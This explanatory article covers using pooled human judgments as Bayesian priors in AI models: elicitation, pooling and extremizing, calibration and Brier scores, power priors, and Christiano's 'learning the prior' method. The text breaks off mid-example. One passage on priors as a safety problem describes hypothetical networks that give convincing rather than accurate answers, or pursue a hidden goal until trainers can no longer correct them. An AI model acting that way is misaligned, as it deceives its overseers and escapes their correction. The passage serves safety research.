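# Using pooled human judgments as priors in AI models of the world

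## What it means to use human judgments as a prior

Using human judgments as a prior means starting a model with what people already believe about a question, then using data to revise that starting point. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a *prior* is what a model assumes before it sees the data at hand. A prior is usually a set of probabilities, but it can also be a built-in preference for some answers over others, such as smooth curves over jagged ones. Updating the prior on data produces the *posterior*. The judgments may come from a panel of doctors, traders on a betting exchange or several thousand paid workers who label photographs.

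In an AI system, many of these assumptions are part of the *world model*, which represents how things are and predicts what will happen, whether or not the system acts. A warehouse robot's world model predicts where a box will land if the robot pushes it, and where it will be in an hour if the robot leaves it alone. No training set covers every box and every push, so some of those predictions depend more on the prior than on data.

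Bayes' rule connects prior and posterior:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here θ is the unknown quantity and y the data. The prior is p(θ). The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of seeing these data for a given value of θ. Dividing by p(y) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. Suppose the residents of a town put the chance of a flood this spring at 30%, and the river gauge then passes its warning mark. In past years the gauge passed the mark in 80% of springs with a flood and 20% of springs without one. The posterior probability of a flood is then 0.3 × 0.8 divided by (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), which is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. If the residents had started at 5%, the same gauge reading would have raised the probability only to 17%.

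Statisticians have been asking experts for priors since the 1960s. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, review the field from Robert Winkler's 1967 comparison of four questioning techniques, through the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on how people misjudge probabilities, to present-day software. They concede that the practice never became routine, and that people who use elicitation tools remain a tiny fraction of those who build probabilistic models. Machine learning researchers turned to human judgment because they needed people to label training pictures, and when several people labeled the same picture, they disagreed. Dawid and Skene had already worked on that problem in 1979, with clinicians instead of crowd workers. Collins (2022), in *Improving Machine Learning Systems by Eliciting and Incorporating Additional Human Knowledge*,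 covers their method alongside newer ways of keeping the disagreement in the training data.

### From people to a posterior

*elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025), a paper on a software package for building priors, divides the work with an expert into setup, elicitation, fitting and evaluation. Working with a crowd adds a pooling step, so the full process is to choose whom to ask, elicit their beliefs, pool the answers, encode the result in a model and update the model on data.

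The choice of people shapes the prior. A specialist knows the subject but may never have put a probability on anything. Roger Cooke devised a check in which analysts mix in "seed" questions whose answers they know, and judge the specialist's other answers by her record on those. Crowd workers are cheaper, but their answers vary more in quality, and some answer without looking at the questions. On a prediction market, traders select themselves, and those who stake more money move the price more.

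*Elicitation* is the procedure for drawing out people's beliefs and recording them in a usable form. The analyst can ask about the model's own parameters, which is efficient if the expert understands them. But even experienced observers struggle with questions like "what is the regression coefficient for age?", and a neural network has millions of parameters that no one can interpret. Alternatively, the analyst can ask about things the expert could observe, such as how many of a hundred similar patients will be back in hospital within a month. Bockting and Bürkner point out that these questions are easy to answer but that the answers often constrain the parameters only loosely.

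Analysts can ask for judgments in several ways. An analyst who wants probabilities fixes an interval and asks how likely the true value is to fall inside it. An analyst who wants quantiles fixes the probability and asks for the value, starting with the one that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below, then splitting each half again to get the quartiles. In an experiment with 103 judges that Mikkola and colleagues cite, quantile questions produced slightly but consistently more accurate answers. People who dislike numbers can instead spread a stack of chips over a row of bins, and the share of chips in a bin becomes its probability. Comparisons require even less of the person. The analyst shows two simulated outcomes and asks which looks more realistic, and after many such answers a classifier can infer which parameter values the person finds credible. For causal links, the analyst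 asks whether one thing directly affects another and how likely the effect is with and without the cause. The answers fill in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows with a table of probabilities for each variable.

How the analyst asks matters because people stay too close to the first number they hear and give ranges that are too narrow. The same person can give different answers to two logically equivalent questions.

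Analysts can pool judgments by formula or through discussion. With a formula, the analyst questions people separately and combines their answers, most simply by averaging. In a discussion, the experts compare their reasons until they settle on one distribution, as in the SHELF protocol from Sheffield. Machine learning has mostly used majority vote, which Collins shows discards information about disagreement. If just under half of the annotators call a picture a dog and the rest call it a cat, the recorded label is "cat", and the model gets no information about how close the vote was. Keeping the frequency of each label preserves that information. Dawid and Skene's method also estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of disagreements and gives careless annotators less weight. Averaging helps most when people err in different directions, because it can't remove a mistake that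 nearly everyone shares.

Encoding turns the pooled answers into a prior that a model can use. Bockting and Bürkner do this by simulation. Their software starts with a trial prior, simulates data from it, compares the quantiles of those data with the quantiles the expert gave, and adjusts the prior until the gap is small. Usually more than one prior fits, so they recommend running the procedure several times from different starting points and showing the results to the expert, who can reject any she finds implausible.

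### A worked example: the crowd says 30%

Suppose a crowd estimates that 30% of new restaurants in a city close within a year. The usual prior for an unknown proportion is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with its mean at *a*/(*a* + *b*), here set to 0.3. The parameters *a* and *b* act like imaginary counts of closures and survivals. Their sum, the *prior strength*, measures how much data it takes to move the model away from its prior.

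At a strength of 20 imaginary observations, the crowd's 30% becomes a Beta(6, 14) prior. In the real data, eight of ten restaurants closed, a rate of 0.80. Bayes' rule reduces to adding the real counts to the imaginary ones, which gives Beta(14, 16) and a posterior mean of 14/30, or 0.47. At a strength of 200, the prior is Beta(60, 140), and the same data raise the mean only to 68/210, or 0.32.

The posterior mean is an average of the crowd's figure and the observed rate, weighted by the two sample sizes. The ten real restaurants carry a third of the weight when the prior has strength 20, but less than 5% when it has strength 200. At that strength, it would take 200 real restaurants to equal the crowd's weight.

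To know how strong the prior should be, the analyst has to ask for more than the figure "30%". One option is to ask for quartiles. Someone whose beliefs match Beta(6, 14) would put the middle half of the probability between roughly 23% and 37%, while someone much surer, whose beliefs match Beta(60, 140), would put it between about 28% and 32%. Mikkola and colleagues also describe a method that uses a hypothetical sample. The analyst says, "Imagine we looked at ten restaurants and eight had closed. What would you say now?" Moving from 30% to 47% implies a strength of 20. The analyst can't use the number of people in the crowd as the strength instead, because two hundred people who have all read the same newspaper article may know little more than one of them does.

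The choice of prior matters less when there is plenty of data. If 800 of 1,000 restaurants had closed, the weaker prior would give an estimate of 0.79 and the stronger one 0.72. This explains the rule of thumb, which Mikkola and colleagues take from the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, that a prior is worth eliciting when people know a good deal and data are scarce.

### Five ways to build the judgments in

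A beta distribution is the textbook way to encode a pooled judgment, but AI developers often use other methods, some of which are priors only by analogy.

| Encoding | Example | A prior in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over parameters | Beta(6, 14) for the share of restaurants that close | Yes |
| Constraint on structure | A causal model of farming may not contain an arrow from harvest to rainfall | Yes, with probability zero for whatever it rules out |
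| Soft labels | The training label for a blurred photograph is 70% deer, 30% horse | No, they are training data |
| Loss over human comparisons | Training penalises a model for scoring the answer people rejected above the one they chose | No, it is a fit to data about people |
| Crowd forecast as an input | A language model gets the market's 30% along with the news reports | Only if the system updates from it by Bayes' rule |

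In the strict sense, a prior gives each hypothesis a probability before the data at hand come in, and Bayes' rule then revises those probabilities. A distribution over parameters fits that description exactly. So would a more ambitious proposal in AI alignment research, which is to have a model learn how plausible people find whole explanations before they look at the data.

A constraint on structure is also a prior, and the strongest of the five. It gives forbidden structures a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so no amount of data can restore an arrow that the crowd wrongly forbade. An analyst who is less sure can give the forbidden structure a small probability instead. The closest equivalent in neural networks is the concept bottleneck that Collins describes, in which people choose a list of concepts and the network has to describe its input in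 those terms before it predicts anything. A network for identifying birds might have to classify beak shape and wing colour first, and could not use any pattern in the picture that the list leaves out.

A *soft label* is a training target that spreads probability over several answers instead of assigning it all to one. It can come from counting many people's single answers or from asking each person for probabilities. Either way, it is data and enters Bayes' rule through the likelihood. Its effect resembles that of a prior, since a network trained to spread its predictions where people are uncertain will do the same on new pictures. If a developer then trains the same network on another task, the weights from the first round act as a prior for the second.

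The model gives each option a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer one option to the other. In the most common version, scores of 2 and 1 predict that people will choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time. The comparison loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring option and 1.31 if not. Training lowers the average loss over thousands of choices. The result is an estimate of what people prefer, which begins to act like a prior when developers use it to steer another model before that model starts on its own task.

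A *crowd forecast* is a single probability pooled from many people, such as the median answer in a survey or the price on a prediction market. On such a market, a contract pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so traders who think a 30-cent contract is too cheap buy it and push the price up. A price of 30 cents is read as a probability of 30%, though economists have shown that the price need not equal the traders' average belief. A model that receives a crowd forecast as an input may start from it and adjust, but it may also copy it, ignore it, or count the same evidence twice by adjusting the market price for news that traders have already read. A crowd forecast can also serve as a training target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available approximation to true probabilities wherever it does not use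 the actual outcomes, an assumption that can be tested.

### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. The *Brier score* is a broader measure, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

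Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Each event that happened adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 2.10, so her Brier score, the average over the ten events, is 0.21. She is perfectly calibrated but does only modestly better than someone who gives every event 50%, which always scores 0.25.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains why a low Brier score does not establish good calibration. The score rewards honest forecasting, because the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. But even true probabilities score above zero unless every event is certain or impossible. They average 0.09 on events with a 10% chance and 0.25 on coin flips, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy, and comparing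 scores across different sets of questions can mislead. Small errors also barely raise the score, since a forecast that is ten percentage points off adds only 0.01 on average.

A direct way to check calibration is to sort forecasts into probability bands and count how often the events in each band happened. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* groups its crowd's forecasts into bands five percentage points wide, because one-point bands make the chart too noisy. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper on automated machine learning whose software began as a market forecaster, has a typical small table that sorts 178 settled contracts from the exchange Polymarket into ten bands. The band for prices between 20 and 30 cents holds 33 contracts. If the market were calibrated, about eight of those events would have happened, but only four (12%) did.

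The row is weak evidence that traders overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern that betting researchers have documented for decades as favourite–longshot bias. With 33 contracts, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors, and it is the largest of the ten gaps in the table. Five of the ten bands err in the opposite direction. Across all the bands up to 55 cents, which contain 160 contracts, prices implied 60 successes and 50 occurred. This also suggests overpricing, but 178 contracts are too few to settle the question.

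*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Polymarket and its US-regulated rival Kalshi. Le finds that the same price implies different probabilities in different subjects. On Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. Political prices are too close to 50% on both exchanges. Le estimates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Ignoring any general tilt towards yes or no, the same correction turns a political 30% into about 17%. An analyst who skips this correction builds the market's bias towards 50% into the prior. The finer patterns are less certain, since Le attributes roughly half of the variation between groups of contracts to estimation noise.

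Le's figures by subject also support Hoessly's warning. The calibration error in this table is the average gap, across ten price bands, between the price and the frequency with which events happened. Resolution measures how far the frequency in each band differs from the overall rate, so it is high when prices separate the events that happen from those that don't.

| Subject (Kalshi) | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
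|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.147 |
| Finance | 0.156 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Entertainment | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| Weather | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| Crypto | 0.174 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Sports | 0.185 | 0.008 | 0.063 |

Politics has the best Brier score despite having by far the worst calibration, because its prices separate likely events from unlikely ones well enough to outweigh how far they are from the true probabilities. The Brier score can be split into parts that measure these two qualities, and Le attributes 0.024 of the score to miscalibration in politics and 0.001 or less everywhere else. Fully correcting the political prices would lower their score from 0.119 to 0.095.

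## Theory: when pooled judgments help and when they mislead

Pooled judgments can improve a model without being especially accurate. Their effect depends on how their error compares with the error in the data and on how much weight the analyst gives them.

### How much weight a crowd deserves

Suppose an analyst mixes the crowd's figure, with weight w, and an estimate from data, with weight 1 − w. The crowd is off by b. The data estimate is right on average but varies from sample to sample with variance v. The mixture is then off by wb on average, and its variance is (1 − w)²v. Its expected squared error is the square of the first plus the second:

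error = w²b² + (1 − w)²v

Setting the derivative of the error with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, v/(b² + v). Including the crowd's judgment reduces the error below v, the error from the data alone, for any positive weight less than 2v/(b² + v), twice the best weight.

The best weight is never zero, so even a very wrong crowd reduces the error if its weight is small enough (Samaniego and Reneau, 1994). In *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, Neath and Langenfeld (2012) show that a prior guess three standard errors from the truth still helps at any weight below 20%. They conclude that prior information makes an estimate worse only when the analyst is both "misguided" and "stubborn". But both formulas contain b, and an analyst who knew b and its direction would subtract it. In practice she has to guess its size, usually from the crowd's record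 on similar questions.

If the true rate is 40%, then b is ten percentage points for the crowd that expected 30% of new restaurants to close within a year. The closure rate observed in a sample of n restaurants has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6/n, or 0.24/n. The table gives the typical error of each estimate (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

| Restaurants observed | Data alone | With a prior of strength 20 | With a prior of strength 200 |
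|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

With ten restaurants, the crowd's mistake is smaller than the sampling error, and even the stronger, overconfident prior cuts the error by more than a third. That prior starts to increase the error at 32 restaurants, and with 1,000 it adds more than a third, while the weaker prior makes almost no difference.

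A prior of strength s has a weight of s/(s + n). Substituting this for w in the formula for the best weight cancels n and gives a best strength of 0.24/b². Here that is 24 imaginary restaurants, whether the analyst has ten real ones or ten thousand. She doesn't need to reduce the prior's strength as data come in, because Bayes' rule already reduces its weight.

### Why a hundred people can be worth three

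The crowd's error b has its own structure. Each person's error consists of a *shared bias* β, which is the same for everyone, and a personal part with variance σ². The personal parts also have a correlation ρ, because people read the same news and talk to each other. The variance of an average over N people is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by N². Adding the squared bias gives:

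crowd's expected squared error = β² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Only the term containing N shrinks as the crowd grows. For independent people the bracket would be 1/N, so its reciprocal, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), is the number of independent people the crowd is equivalent to. With ρ = 0.3, ten people are equivalent to 2.7 independent people, a hundred are equivalent to 3.3, and no crowd is equivalent to more than 3.34. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources with correlated errors and found them "remarkably low".

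Suppose people's guesses about restaurants have a σ of 15 points and a shared bias of five. An analyst who asks 100 people and assumes their guesses are independent and unbiased expects the average to be off by 1.5 points, so she gives her prior a strength of 0.24/0.015², or about 1,070 imaginary restaurants. If the correlation between people's errors is ρ = 0.3, the average is typically off by 9.7 points, including the effect of the bias. That justifies a strength of only about 26, so her prior is some forty times too strong. Asking a million more people would lower the typical error only to 9.6 points, while asking 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would lower it to 7.0.

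### Averaging probabilities and pushing them outwards

Analysts usually pool people's probabilities for a single event in one of two ways. A *linear pool* averages the probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* averages the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back into a probability. Forecasts of 50% and 99% give 74.5% in a linear pool and 91% in a logarithmic one, because a forecast close to certainty has very large log-odds. For the same reason, a single forecast of 0% makes the logarithmic pool 0%, unless another forecast is 100%, in which case the pool is undefined.

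Both methods can give probabilities that are not extreme enough. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. Both methods return 2/3, which is correct if the experts saw the same flip. But if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice in two flips and the correct answer is 3/4, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can reach. With ten experts who each saw a separate head, the correct answer would be 11/12.

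Forecasters deal with this by *extremizing*, or pushing the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. One common formula turns p into pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. For the two experts who saw different flips, the right value of a is 1.58. Le's correction of political market prices had a similar effect, moving 70% to about 83%.

The right size of the push depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) advises heavy extremizing for forecasts from widely different sources and little for those of people who work closely together. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that teams of *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, often need almost none, because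 each member's forecast already reflects nearly everything the team knows. When the overlap is unknown, a small push is still a reasonable bet. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one model of how forecasters share information, that such a push improves the pool more often than it worsens it, though possibly only slightly more than half the time.

Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and two doctors, each with a different test result, both give one patient a 20% chance of having it. Each result raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. If the results are independent once we know whether the patient is ill, together they raise the odds to about 0.56:1, a probability of 36%. Extremizing with a = 2 would give 6%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*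 (2017) argues for this reason that a pooling rule should include the forecasters' starting probability. In its models, the correct answer is sometimes closer to 50% than the average forecast, and this happens more often as forecasters share more information.

Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, tested pooling rules on 376 people who each rated 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. A single rating was on the right side of 50% for 62% of claims. Averaging 100 ratings raised that to about 75%, and averaging their log-odds raised it to about 77%. Both averages were underconfident. Adding the log-odds, which would be correct if everyone had independent evidence, gave the same yes-or-no answers as averaging them but was far too confident. The raters' evidence apparently overlapped only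 partly.

An analyst could choose a point between the average and the sum by estimating the effective number of independent ratings, but this is difficult when few pairs of people have rated the same claims. Stinson and colleagues instead fitted a correction curve to 100 claims whose answers they knew. On 950 other claims, the corrected probabilities closely matched how often the claims were true.

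### When the crowd and the model share evidence

The first error formula assumes that the crowd's error is uncorrelated with the error in the data. If the two errors have covariance c, the best weight for the crowd becomes (v − c)/(b² + v − 2c). Suppose the crowd has read the survey the analyst is using and repeats its result with some slips of memory. Then c equals v and the best weight is zero, but the simpler formula would still give the crowd some weight.

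Bayes' rule gives wrong answers in the same way when an analyst counts the same evidence twice. In the flood example, residents who began at 30% should move to 63% once the river gauge passes its warning mark. If they have already seen the gauge when the analyst asks them, they say 63%, and the analyst gets 87% by updating on the gauge again. A developer who blends an AI forecaster's probability with a market price risks the same error, since both may depend on the same news.

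Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that combining a person's answer with a perfect model's predictions can make those predictions worse. They study a method by Kerrigan and colleagues that summarises human answers in a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each answer for each true label. The method multiplies the model's probability for each label by how often people give that person's answer when the label is correct, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

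Suppose a model gives a blurred photograph a 70% chance of showing a deer and a 30% chance of showing a horse, and 70% of photographs exactly like it do show deer. A person looks at it and answers "deer", as people do for 80% of deer and 20% of horses. The method then raises the probability of a deer to 90% (0.7 × 0.8/(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2)). But the person saw only the pixels, and the model had already used all the information in them, so the correct probability is still 70%. The method provably gives wrong probabilities whenever the model is already ideal for the information it has, people's answers are informative, and both use the same information. The error comes from assuming that human and model err independently once the true label is fixed. A second model trained on the human answers and the first model's probabilities can learn that the answers add nothing.

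Their experiments fit the theory. One combined 28,997 human classifications of ImageNet pictures with versions of an image classifier that differed in how well calibrated they were. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. Another experiment used photographs of skin lesions and simulated the humans with other classifiers. The best-calibrated image model gave the best combination when the simulated human received only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body, but the worst-calibrated model gave the most accurate combination when the simulated human received the same image as the model. A person with separate information is therefore a much safer addition to a good model than one who looks at the same picture.

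Nalisnick and colleagues also show that a label alone discards part of what a person knows, because someone who is 51% sure of "deer" gives the same answer as someone who is certain. In their simulations, even the best possible combination of a model's probabilities and one human label had an average calibration error of 9 to 14 percentage points across groups of cases the human could tell apart. Collecting many answers for each case would recover the missing probabilities, which is a reason to use soft labels.

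### A base rate from the wrong population

A prior can be accurate for one population and badly wrong for another. Saka (2026) encountered this problem in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* when predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. The court had found one in 89.8% of the training cases, but Saka tested language models on a balanced sample of 100 cases with a violation and 100 without.

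Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case and gave an overall probability of a violation and a score for every paragraph. The overall probabilities had Brier scores of 0.197 and 0.207. Saka then put the paragraph scores through a series of formulas that included a Bayesian update from the 89.8% base rate. The resulting probabilities had Brier scores of 0.451 and 0.453, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A plain average of the same paragraph scores had Brier scores of 0.205 and 0.212.

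Saka blames the mismatch between the base rate and the balanced sample. Such a mismatch can do a lot of damage. A forecaster who gave every case 89.8% would score 0.09 on cases like those in the training data and 0.41 on the balanced sample. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the formulas also treated twenty or more overlapping paragraphs per case as independent evidence, and one of the combination rules was so unreliable on long cases that Saka recommends removing it. The Bayesian formula also divides each paragraph's score by the base rate, so a neutral score of 50% counts as evidence of almost nine to one against a violation. The comparison with plain averaging shows that the formulas as a whole ruined the calibration, but it doesn't show that the prior alone was responsible.

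A crowd's base rate can fail in the same way as this prior, which came from training data. People estimating how many restaurants close may be thinking of the whole city, while the model's data come from restaurants that a bank has flagged as risky. An analyst who knows both base rates can correct for the difference by multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. In Saka's sample, that would bring a case with no evidence either way from 89.8% back to 50%.

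### When data wash a prior out

The restaurant priors mattered less as data came in, and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the same happens in a wide range of models. Under certain regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the estimate the data alone would give. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, note that researchers often cite the theorem to defend priors they chose for convenience. They object that psychologists often study groups too small for the theorem to help, and show that a prior which doesn't match the process behind the true parameters can make inference misleading. They propose adjusting the posterior's intervals until they contain the true parameters at the stated rate, whatever those parameters are.

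Evidence can raise a very small prior probability, but not one of zero. A hypothesis that starts at one in a million reaches about even odds after 20 independent observations that are each twice as likely if it is true as if it is false. An analyst who uses a logarithmic pool should therefore not let people answer exactly 0% or 100%, because one participant could then permanently rule out a hypothesis.

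Data that don't bear on the question also can't correct a pooled judgment. If two causal explanations predict exactly the same observations, every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the crowd's prior. Other questions, such as whether a donated kidney should go to the younger of two patients, have no outcome that could settle them. Collecting more answers from people gives a more precise estimate of what they think, but if the question is whether they are right, it doesn't reduce the shared bias β in the posterior.

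Finally, an analyst can keep the prior from washing out by strengthening it as the sample grows, for instance by always giving the crowd as much weight as the data. *Empirical Likelihood with Generative AI* (2026) proves results both for priors whose influence fades and for priors whose influence persists. If the influence persists, it recommends correcting the source of the prior before using it.

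### Discounting the source, or correcting it

The older remedy is to discount the source. In a *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, the analyst treats the source as a set of earlier observations and raises their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 she ignores the source, and at 1 she gives each of its observations the same weight as a new one. For the restaurants, this scales the imaginary counts, so a power of 0.1 turns Beta(60, 140) into Beta(6, 14).

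Choosing the power is the hard part. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) reviews methods that set it by measuring how much the source conflicts with the new data. It warns that a poor source can be given more weight when an unusual new sample happens to resemble it.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the best power:

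a₀ = d/(2N₀D + d)

Here d is the number of unknown parameters, N₀ the number of observations in the source, and D the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation, a measure of how much the source's distribution differs from the new one. The resulting strength, a₀N₀, cannot exceed d/(2D), however large the source is. For a crowd that says 30% when the truth is 40%, this limit is 23 observations. The squared-error formula gives almost the same number, 24, although Reznik minimises a different loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens.

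Reznik also calculates how much the wrong power increases log loss. For a source of 1,000 observations with a rate of 30%, when the true rate is 50%, the best power is about 0.006, so the source counts as six observations. Over 4,096 new outcomes, the discounted prior then adds 3.2 units of log loss compared with knowing the true rate, while the source at full weight adds 67.4. The paper's formulas give an increase of about 3.9 with no source. Compared with using no source, the best power therefore saves less than one unit, while full weight adds more than 60. Doubling the best power adds only about 0.15 units per parameter, so a rough estimate of D is enough. That estimate still requires evidence, such as the spread among several earlier sources, which a single crowd answering a single new question doesn't provide.

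Discounting a source reduces the influence of both its errors and its useful information. The alternative is to correct its answers first. In *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, O'Hagan and Ročková (2025) built priors by asking an AI model to label imaginary cases and counting each as a fraction of a real one. In *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, Choi and O'Hagan (2026) also use real labelled cases to learn how the source errs, then adjust its answers before building the prior. Their sources are AI systems, but the mathematics would be the same for a crowd.

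They show that, to a first approximation, an uncorrected source shifts the estimate by γ/(1 + γ) times the source's error, where γ is the prior strength divided by the number of real observations. This fraction is the weight w from the first error formula. If the prior always counts as much as the data, γ is 1 and half of the source's error remains, no matter how many observations are added.

In Choi and O'Hagan's tests at γ = 1, the uncorrected prior did badly. Their 90% intervals for a quantile of gene activity in yeast almost never contained the true value. When they estimated how income varies with age in California, coverage worsened as the sample grew. They then corrected the source by quantile mapping, which replaces each predicted value with the real value of the same rank in the labelled sample. Coverage returned to about 90% for income, and for gene activity it became competitive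 with that of an established method for using AI predictions in statistics.

They also tried to identify which of six skin diseases a patient had, using 58 labelled patients and GPT 5.5's probability estimates for another 235. As a raw prior, these estimates raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and only within a narrow range of prior strengths. After correction, the estimates raised accuracy by up to 4.9 points and helped at every strength tested, from 0.01 to 64 times the weight of the real data.

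The correction has to suit the error. Quantile mapping can correct a crowd's estimates when they are all too high, but it keeps the crowd's ranking, so it can't help when the crowd rates the riskiest restaurants as the safest. Like Stinson and colleagues' correction curve, it also needs cases with known answers.

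## Theory: learning a human prior over explanations

A correction learned from cases with known answers works only when the new cases resemble the old ones. When they don't, the model has to generalise, and its prior determines how. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed giving AI systems a human prior to use in such cases. This prior would cover whole explanations of the data instead of single quantities such as a closure rate. He called the method "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him, calls it "imitative generalisation".

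### The prior a network starts with

A neural network has a prior even if nobody chose one. Many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well, and the details of training determine which one the developer gets. It may be the setting with the smallest weights, the one training finds most easily, or the one that works best when training randomly switches off parts of the network. None of these criteria has much to do with what a person would believe after seeing the same data.

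*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022) describes a computer game in which an agent learns to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earn the same reward in training, so the network's prior alone determines which goal the agent pursues when someone moves the coin.

Christiano, in *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), argues that the wrong prior makes networks need more data and generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse. He gives two reasons to treat this as a safety problem, even if safe and unsafe AI systems share the flaw and it doesn't put the safe ones at a disadvantage. First, a model that answers questions nobody can check might learn to give the answers its trainers find most convincing rather than accurate ones, which could be simpler for a network. Second, a network might acquire an unrelated goal and predict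 well only because that serves the goal during training, then stop once its trainers can no longer correct it. In both cases the training data may not separate the good network from the bad one, so the prior would determine which one training produces.

### How the method works

Christiano's example is forecasting. A planner has a set of past questions with known outcomes and a set of questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, she can hire someone to study the past questions and forecast the new ones. If there are too many new questions, she can pay people to forecast a random sample of them and train a model to predict those forecasts. The model only has to generalize to other questions from the same pool, because people have already made the harder step from past to future.

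This stops working when the past data contain billions of examples, since nobody can study them all. Christiano's solution is to put the lessons of the data into a text, Z, that a person can read. For forecasting, Z might contain a few rules for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. People judge how plausible Z is before they see any data. They also judge, case by case, how likely each answer is if Z is true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, because comparing thousands of possible texts takes far more judgments than people could supply. A search then looks for the text with the highest score:

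score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the plausibility of the text Z. The sum covers all past cases, where x is a case and y is its known answer. f(y | x, Z) estimates the probability that a person who accepted Z would assign to y.

The score is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the term log p(y), which is the same for every text and so doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the cases are independent once Z is fixed, the highest-scoring text is the explanation a person would find most probable if she could update on all the data. People then use that text to answer a random sample of the new cases, and a final model trained to imitate their answers handles the rest.

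As the search moves to new texts, people have to judge some of those too, and the models that imitate them have to learn from the new judgments. Otherwise the search could end on a text that a model rates as plausible but people would reject.

In Christiano's method, the score depends on the predictions people make with Z. The imitating model learns to match people's answers, whether or not they are true, so a useful fact about the data raises the score only if it is in Z. A simpler plan would reward a model for accurate predictions and penalise it for explanations that sound wrong, but that model could predict by one method and write a plausible explanation of another.

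The forecasting version also needs judges who don't know how the past questions turned out. Someone who remembers who won an election will give the winner a high probability whatever Z contains, so the sum won't separate good texts from bad ones.

### Huskies on snow

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers are familiar with dogs but can't identify all the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. One possible text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is an instruction to answer "husky" if the lower half of the picture is mostly white. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well.

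Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, and that people using either text give the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each one. Suppose also that people assign a prior probability of 1 in 100 to the wolf description and 1 in 100,000 to the white-pixel rule.

| Text | log Prior(Z) | Fit to 1,000 photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf description | −4.6 | −51.3 | −55.9 |
| White-pixel rule | −11.5 | −51.3 | −62.8 |

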